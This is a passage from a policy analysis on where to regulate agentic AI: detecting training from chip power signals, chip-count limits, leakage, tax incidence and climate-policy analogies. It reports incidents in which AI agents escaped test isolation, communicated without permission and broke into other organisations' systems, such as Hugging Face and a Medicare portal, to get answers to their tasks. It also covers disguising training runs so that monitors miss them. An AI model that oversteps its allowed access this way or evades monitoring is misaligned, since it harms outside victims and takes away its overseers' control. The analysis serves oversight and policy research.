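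| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Hardest disguised cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% accuracy on disguises new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip, 930 undisguised recordings of five seconds each | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
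| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 87% detected within a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

Even an accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If 100 of 10,000 monitored machines were secretly training, the classifier would flag 99 of them at those rates, along with 303 that are not, so about three in four alarms would be false. An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection, not a penalty. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining a day of readings, but they warn that large batches of ordinary inference may produce a rhythm like that of training.

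Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective one in Kimpson and colleagues' study raised the compute needed by 81% to 93%, although they measured this on a very small model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more pessimistic and describes many such signals as easy to fake with an overhead that a determined actor could accept. Both views may be right, since overhead that deters a company might not deter a government.

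### Why rollouts look like ordinary use

Generating a rollout takes the same computation as answering a customer, and only the later update to the model makes it part of training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stood out most because of this update, and every training recording they made included at least one update. Neither their training runs nor the types of training that Rahman and Tajdari list included reinforcement learning, so the accuracy figures may be too high for agentic training.

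Generating rollouts took a quarter of the compute in the worked example, but it would take a larger share of the chips' time because they generate text less efficiently. If they ran at 5% of peak speed while generating and 30% while training, the relative times would be:

Generating rollouts: 2 / 0.05 = 40

Training on them: 6 / 0.30 = 20

Two-thirds of the chips' time would then look like inference. If the developer trained on only the best tenth of its rollouts, training time would fall from 20 units to 2, and about 95% of their time would look like inference.

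An inspector could still find the training. Suppose the developer uses separate chips for generating rollouts and for training, in proportion to the time each takes, and the inspector's probe makes no mistakes. If two-thirds of the chips are generating rollouts, a random sample of ten has a 98% chance of including at least one that is training. If 95% are generating rollouts, the inspector would need to check about 60 chips for a 95% chance of finding one that is training.

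Measuring the size of the run is harder. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text its model generates, an inspector who counted only the chips visibly training would miss most of the compute and place the run below MIRI's limit on post-training. To count the rest, the inspector needs records of who requested the text, which would show accounts and payments for customers or task numbers and scores for training. Chips that generate text for training must also repeatedly receive new versions of the model, which is unusual for an ordinary service. Network monitoring might detect these updates, but none of the three studies tested it.

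*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they cannot join a large training run. This is a good check on pretraining, in which chips constantly exchange results, but a weaker one on agentic training, because rollouts are independent and a poorly connected group of chips could still generate them.

### MIRI's 16-chip limit

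MIRI's treaty is an example of strict chip control. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days, and inspectors would have to approve larger runs in person. Smaller clusters could stay outside the system.

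Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly because training on 16 chips is slow. At half of peak speed, the chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The same calculation is less reassuring for post-training.

| Training on 16 H100 chips | FLOP | Time at 50% of peak speed | Time at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying Northfield's previous agent | 8 × 10²¹ | 6 days | 29 days |
| MIRI's limit on post-training | 10²³ | 73 days | 1 year |
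| The worked example | 4 × 10²³ | 292 days | 4 years |
| MIRI's limit on any training run | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10 years |

The 10% column is more realistic for reinforcement learning. At that speed, the chip limit seriously hinders training a new agent from its own rollouts, but it hardly slows down someone copying an existing agent. Keeping rollouts confidential would do more to prevent copying than counting chips would.

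The limit would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and could probably find those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, the number in the worked example, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, but governments would still have to locate chips already sold.

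Better hardware could eventually replace some inspections. Scher and colleagues think chips with secure built-in monitoring are probably two to five years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a workable scheme for international agreements. The scheme would need purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre that the participating countries had jointly verified. A national regulator can start with less, because it can send inspectors into a company's offices and punish false statements.

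### Where training could go instead

Leakage occurs when regulated activity moves to people or places the rule does not cover. A developer might split a training run among several cloud companies or many small sites. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that regulators can detect this if each cloud company can recognise training on its own machines. Agentic training is harder to detect this way than pretraining, because rollouts are easy to generate at separate sites and look like inference at each one. Model updates are harder to spread across sites because they require machines to exchange much more data, so inspectors should look for the updates and trace the rollouts from there. MIRI's treaty rightly counts networked chips as one cluster, though small, scattered machines would be difficult to find.

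Moving training abroad is less of a problem for rules that apply to sales. The EU can demand training records from any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company trained it. A developer that used an agent only inside its foreign offices would escape such rules, so regulating internal use again requires cooperation between governments.

How much leakage matters depends on how far behind the next developer is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, they expected the next actor to catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates from advocates of a global treaty, and the gaps may have changed since. If the lead is six months, Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 would use up about a quarter of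 it, a year's wait for a licence would use up all of it, and filing a disclosure form would use up almost none.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download, make the problem worse because they let a company start agentic training without first catching up in pretraining. Scher and colleagues described DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open models, as near the frontier in 2025. For a few million dollars, someone could give a model like these as much reinforcement learning as in the worked example. A government can require domestic companies to declare that training, but not people abroad. Restricting only the leading laboratories therefore achieves less as open models get closer to the best closed ones.

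### Policing developers and policing deployers

There are far fewer developers than deployers. If ten developers crossed the higher compute threshold and each needed 20 full-time inspectors, the regulator would need 200 inspectors. If 100,000 organisations used agents and each needed one week of an inspector's time a year, the regulator would need about 2,200. The number of deployers is illustrative, but Codex alone has millions of weekly users.

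Deployers are easier to police in other respects. When a bank's agent corrupts a customer's records, the customer has a reason to complain, while an undeclared training run may have no victim to report it. Many deployers also use agents through the developer's own service, so a regulator could get records about thousands of them from one company. Those records would not cover deployers that run open models on their own computers.

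A regulator that overlooked 5% of banks would still protect the customers of the rest, but one that overlooked a single large developer might miss the most capable agent in the country. Random checks can therefore work for deployers, whereas enforcing a rule on training requires a complete account of the computing at every large developer. The regulator could start with the training runs those developers have declared, then compare each site's total computing with its logs and require the developer to explain any difference.

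## Choosing between the levers

Regulators can inspect a few large developers more easily than every organisation that uses an agent, but that does not settle whom to regulate. The hypothesis of supply-driven agency holds that developers would train for autonomy whatever their customers wanted. Even if that is true, it does not follow, in a simple market, that a rule on developers would work better than a rule on buyers.

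### A charge on buyers or sellers

Suppose developers sell agents' work by the unit. At a price of P, buyers want 100 − P units and developers offer P units. Supply equals demand at a price of 50, with 50 units sold.

The government then charges 20 for each unit. If developers have to pay, they keep P − 20 and offer that many units:

100 − P = P − 20, so P = 60 and Q = 40

If buyers have to pay, each unit costs them P + 20:

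100 − (P + 20) = P, so P = 40 and Q = 40

In both cases, buyers spend 60 per unit, developers keep 40 and output falls from 50 to 40. The division of a tax's real burden, which economists call its incidence, depends on how strongly each side responds to price, not on which side the law requires to send in the money.

To adapt the example to supply-driven agency, suppose developers offer nearly the same amount at any price, Q = 40 + 0.2P. The market still settles at 50 units and a price of 50, but the charge now reduces output only to 46.7, again whether developers or buyers pay it. If developers hardly respond to money, a government needs to limit quantity or regulate conduct directly, and even a quantity limit could in principle apply to either side.

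This equivalence holds only if every agent is sold, all the harm comes after the sale, and the government can reach buyers and sellers equally well. It also assumes that a unit is the same for every customer and that nobody abroad can replace what the rule removes. Agents fit all of these assumptions poorly, and the case for regulating training depends on how badly each one fails.

### When the developer is also the user

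Suppose developers also use 30 units themselves, without a sale, and keep doing so whatever happens in the market.

| Rule | Units sold | Internal use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Charge of 20 on sales, whoever pays | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Charge of 32 on sales, whoever pays | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| Charge of 20 on all units, if internal use also falls by a fifth | 40 | 24 | 64 |

The charge on sales used to cut output by 20%. With internal use included, it cuts the total by only 12.5%. The government could restore the 20% cut by raising the charge to 32, but customers would bear the whole reduction because the charge doesn't affect developers' own agents.

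It still makes no difference whether the buyer or the seller pays. The rule misses the 30 units because it begins at a sale, and a duty on developers that began at release would miss them too. Regulating developers therefore reaches internal use only if the rule begins before release.

Even a charge on internal use might not reduce it. If developers value their own research agents at far more than 20 per unit, they will pay the charge and keep all 30. A cap of 64 units on total output might not reduce it either, because developers could keep 30 for themselves and sell only 34. A government worried about internal use needs conditions on that use, such as monitoring.

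A rule on sales could even increase internal use. If developers move half of the lost 10 units from serving customers to internal research, the total is 75 instead of 70. This is a realistic possibility, because OpenAI quickly found other work for most of the computing it took from Astra in August.

### Harm before a sale, and one model for everyone

In the simple market, it doesn't matter when the government collects its charge, but timing matters a great deal if an agent can do harm during training or testing. If a developer trains ten experimental models for every one it sells, a safety duty that begins at the sale covers only one model in eleven, and only after the riskiest experiments are over.

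When many customers share a model, retraining it can also be cheaper than having each customer add a safeguard. Northfield could retrain its agent to ask for approval at a cost of $40 million a year. If its 100,000 customers each spent $2,000 a year on a safeguard instead, the total would be $200 million. But if only 1,000 customers had connected the agent to anything it could damage, their safeguards would cost $2 million. Retraining is cheaper if more than 20,000 customers need a safeguard.

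Training is the better place to correct agent behavior that is dangerous everywhere, such as hiding actions from monitors. Customers can often deal more cheaply with behavior that is dangerous only in some workplaces, such as changing records without asking. The choice depends on the behavior and how many people are exposed to it, not on whether developers or customers wanted the agents to be autonomous.

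### What climate policy suggests

Economists have compared supply-side and demand-side rules in detail for fossil fuels. Most climate policy targets demand, through carbon taxes and emissions trading. Supply-side policy restricts extraction, for example by banning new coal mines. Asheim and Harstad (2026), in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*, find that the two are perfect substitutes under ideal conditions, as in the simple market above, but become complements when countries can benefit from others' restraint without joining in.

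The same numbers can illustrate why. Suppose the original market, without internal use, consists of a home country and the rest of the world, each with half the developers and half the buyers, and only the home country imposes a charge.

| Charge in the home country | World price | Home developers supply | Foreign developers supply | Home buyers use | Foreign buyers use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
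| None | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 20 on developers | 55 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 20 on buyers | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 45 |
| 10 on each | 50 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 45 |

A charge on home developers raises the world price, so foreign developers produce more. Their extra 2.5 units replace a third of the 7.5 that home developers cut. A charge on home buyers lowers the price, so foreign buyers use 2.5 units more. If the country splits the charge between developers and buyers, the price stays at 50 and foreign production and use don't change. The total falls by the same 5 units, with no leakage.

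Asheim and Harstad worry about the second kind of leakage, because demand-side policies alone make fuel cheaper, which increases the reward for a country that abandons a climate treaty. Holtsmark (2018), in *Supply side climate policy in Norway*, cites work by Michael Hoel showing that combining a production tax with a consumption tax is best when cooperation is incomplete. The usual objection to restricting supply is the first kind of leakage. Ecofiscal Commission's *Arguments for and against “supply-side” climate policies* warns that foreign producers may increase their output.

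For AI agents, the size of each leak depends on who can respond fastest. A home rule on training leaks little if foreign developers are short of chips, because they cannot quickly replace the agents it prevents, but it leaks more if they can start from a good open model. Limits on purchases alone would probably also leak, because foreign buyers can subscribe to a cheaper agent within minutes, although capacity for most agents is not scarce in the way that oil is.

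Two other arguments for restricting fossil fuel supply apply well to AI agents. Mines and wells are few, and their owners already measure their output, which makes them easier to monitor than millions of users. Also, once a mine is built, it keeps operating as long as the price of its output covers its running costs. Northfield would likewise keep selling a finished agent at any price above the cost of running it, even if it regretted spending up to $340 million on training. A rule made before the money is spent therefore meets less resistance than one made after.

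The analogy fails in other ways, some of which strengthen the case for regulating training. A tonne of coal can be burned only once, but one trained agent can serve millions of customers, and a thief can copy it. Preventing one dangerous training run may therefore do much more good than leaving one tonne in the ground, though a limit on training does nothing about copies that already exist. An agent can also do damage before anybody buys it, whereas coal does most of its climate damage when it is burned.

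A uniform limit on training will stop some harmless agents and permit some dangerous ones, because the harm from an agent varies with its access and supervision. A uniform limit on coal is much more precise, because a tonne of coal produces about the same emissions in any power station.

Governments also have less direct control over AI training than over fossil fuel supply. *Partners, Not Rivals* reports that fossil fuels owned by the US federal government account for emissions equal to about 24% of the national total. The government could restrict that supply as its owner, but it owns no comparable share of frontier training. Holtsmark describes a proposal by Bård Harstad for climate-conscious countries to buy foreign fuel deposits and leave them unused, which would eliminate supply-side leakage. Paying a foreign laboratory not to train would not work as well, because another company could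 buy chips and train the same kind of agent.

Leakage over time may be worse for AI than for oil. Oil owners who expect strict rules in ten years have a reason to sell now, which economists call the green paradox. *Supply versus demand-side policies in the presence of carbon leakage* (2016) derives a mix of producer and consumer taxes that allows for leakage both to other places and to earlier dates. A developer that expected a training limit next year could likewise rush to finish a large run, and the resulting model would remain useful for years, whereas oil sold early is soon used up. A limit on training should therefore take effect soon after its announcement, or include duties for models trained before it took effect.

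The climate literature also offers a political argument for regulating both supply and demand. Asheim, Fæhn and colleagues recommend using the two kinds of policy together because they distribute costs and benefits differently. Limits on training would fall most directly on the few countries with leading laboratories, while limits on use would affect every country that wanted agents. Governments already regulate both supply and demand in other industries. Australia, for example, requires a licence to produce tobacco, taxes smokers heavily and bans smoking in enclosed public places.

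### Three incidents and an invented case

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity problems, but they got onto the internet, communicated without permission and entered another company's systems, largely to look for answers to their tasks.

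Training probably contributed. OpenAI found that probing beyond the limits of a task became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, which then reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 test problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI is now adding graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

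But weak safeguards also contributed. In later tests, the instructions and scaffold that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company's current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but the tests that led to the breach had no such monitoring. An internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

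The case at Anthropic had more to do with operations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

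Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to give the model the right aims), and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and training still seems to have mattered. The oldest of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic rightly warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

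In June 2026, while researching public spending on medicines, another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that.

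This case is the clearest counterexample to the idea that the source of the pressure determines where harm occurs. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that it assigns such research questions because they resemble the ones users might ask. The agent was learning to do something customers want, and it did harm before any customer could use it. Training an agent to meet customer demand can evidently cause accidents that only a rule on developers would cover.

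The three incidents all happened inside or alongside a developer's own work, so this fourth, invented case illustrates harm after a sale. A letting agency pays for access to a model that its developer trained only to answer questions. An agency employee writes a scaffold that lets the model read email and manage tenants' accounts. When a tenant asks for a copy of a lease, the agent sends out the bank details of 3,000 other tenants.

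The table shows how the main levers would have applied to all four cases if each lever had already been in force and the developers' models had been large enough to trigger it.

| Lever | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal | Letting agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training form and incident reports | Yes, during training. A regulator could have heard of the internet access in late May | Partly, because the fault was in a test. The regulator could have heard in July | Yes, if the run counted as training. Australia could have heard in August | No, because there was no agentic training |
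| Compute threshold | Yes, before training, but only by triggering other duties | Yes, in the same way | Yes, in the same way | No |
| Safety case or licence, with tests of containment | Yes, before and during training. It could have exposed the way out and required monitoring | Only if it covered tests. It could have exposed the internet connection | Yes, before the run. It could have required an alarm or removed internet access | No |
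| Mandatory pause | Yes, from late May. It could have stopped the work six weeks before the attack | Yes, on discovery. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests anyway | On discovery in August, which was too late to prevent the breach | No |
| Support for non-agentic systems | Perhaps, during tests, if a predictor had served as a guardrail | Perhaps, in the same way | Perhaps, in the same way | Perhaps, in use. A guardrail could have blocked the email |
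| Procurement rules | No, because there was no sale | No | Only through Australia's other contracts with OpenAI | No, because the buyer is private |
| Liability | After the harm. It could have made weak containment more expensive | After the harm, once the victims knew | After the harm, once the agency knew | After the harm. It could have made the agency limit the agent's access |

### What the cases add

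Rules on sales would have done almost nothing in the three real cases, but this partly reflects how the cases were found. OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed their own training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and such a review cannot find an agent that a letting agency built badly. The three incidents therefore show that agents can cause harm before they are sold, but not how often this happens compared with harm in use.

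A rule that covered only training would also have missed Anthropic's incidents and the attack on Hugging Face, which all happened in tests. The Medicare breach is harder to classify. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says it happened "during internal training and evaluation", but in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company says it happened during evaluation. A developer could exploit that ambiguity if a legal duty depended on the distinction. Containment rules should therefore cover every run in which a large developer's model uses tools, whether the developer calls it training or testing.

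These rules should also cover contractors. Irregular ran the environment in Anthropic's case, and OpenAI has reported that its models, too, reached the internet from an Irregular environment that was meant to be isolated. If a rule applied only in the developer's own data centre, the developer could comply and still have an unrestricted model tested in a poorly isolated environment elsewhere.

Developers cannot use their ordinary product safeguards in every test, because a cybersecurity test is meant to measure what a model could do without them. For these tests, containment has to be strong enough to replace the missing safeguards, and live monitoring has to catch containment failures. The Medicare agent was answering research questions, so there was less reason to run it without the usual safeguards.

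Liability would have worked poorly in these cases because the victims often did not know that anything had happened. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to disclose an accident, so liability for training accidents needs to come with a duty to report them.

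Voluntary reporting has improved under pressure. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors training in real time and told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours. The Medicare agency was not told until 83 days after the breach. One quick report is not much evidence, but detecting incidents during training is plainly more useful than searching for them months later, which has been costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day.

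OpenAI still had to invent its own rules for what to report. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in training, testing and deployment. Some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough (Fortune, 2026). Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting, and CNA describes an American bill that would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight. Mandatory reporting may be the easiest lever to enact, because the company most affected has shown little open opposition.

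None of these duties would help the letting agency's tenants. US state laws on data breaches would require the agency to notify them, and liability for negligence would give it a reason to restrict the AI agent's access.

### Which levers for which hypothesis

Because of the Medicare case, two measures should come first under all three hypotheses. Large developers should have to test the containment of their training and test runs, with live monitoring, and they should have to report incidents within days. Agents can escape whether developers are training them for customers or for their own research. The choice of later measures depends more on which hypothesis is right.

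| If agency is | First | Next | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-driven | Containment and incident reports | Training forms that cover internal models, mandatory pauses, then reviewed safety cases | Limits on the largest runs, with other countries if possible |
| Demand-driven | Containment and incident reports | Liability, insurance and shared purchasing standards | Grants for predictors where buyers want a judgement |
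| A product of feedback | Containment and incident reports | Training forms and purchasing standards together | Tighter conditions on training and use, in step |

Under **supply-driven agency**, charges would change little, so the government needs conduct rules that apply before release. Training forms come before safety cases because officials need them to identify which internal runs to review more closely. Limits on the size of runs come last because they give up the most benefits and, if one country acts alone, push the most training abroad. Liability and procurement rules would still be worth having for the agents that developers sell, but a government should not expect them to slow the training of agents that developers don't sell.

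Under **demand-driven agency**, developers respond to profit, so making careless autonomy less profitable should change how they train agents without an order from a regulator. Liability for both developers and deployers would come next, followed by insurance as accident records accumulate, while groups of public buyers agreed on the same terms. Buyers can reward safer agents only if they can identify them, so developers should publish part of the training form. A general limit on agentic training would be hard to justify, since customers would presumably stop paying for agents that cost them more in accidents than they saved. Conditions on training are still necessary for harms that fall on outsiders and harms too large for anyone to pay for.

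**Feedback** makes small changes grow. Suppose a 1% fall in training leads to a 1% fall in sales, because the agents are worse, and a 1% fall in sales leads to a 0.5% fall in training, because there is less money. If a government first cuts training by 10%, sales fall by 10%, training falls by another 5%, and so on:

Total fall in training = 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20%

If a rule first cuts sales by 10%, sales also end up 20% lower, but training falls by only 5 + 2.5 + … = 10%. With these invented numbers, intervening at training reduces training twice as much. That advantage would shrink if training depended more on sales, and disappear if each 1% fall in sales cut training by nearly 1%.

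A government facing feedback between developers and buyers should act on both, as the split charge in the two-country example suggests. It could require large developers to reward agents for stopping safely, and have public buyers demand the same behaviour. The training rule would then also help developers sell their agents, and buyers would have more suitable agents to choose from. The government could tighten both requirements together as tests improved.

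The evidence points to feedback in coding and office work and to supply-driven agency in AI research, so a government may need two of these sequences at once. It could apply the feedback sequence to agents for sale and the supply-driven one to agents that developers train for their own research. It could then use the first year of training forms to adjust how it divides its effort. If research tasks took 45% of agentic compute across the industry, as they did at Northfield, inspectors should spend more of their time on internal runs. If nearly all agentic compute went to tasks that customers were already paying for, the government could put more of its effort into liability and purchasing.
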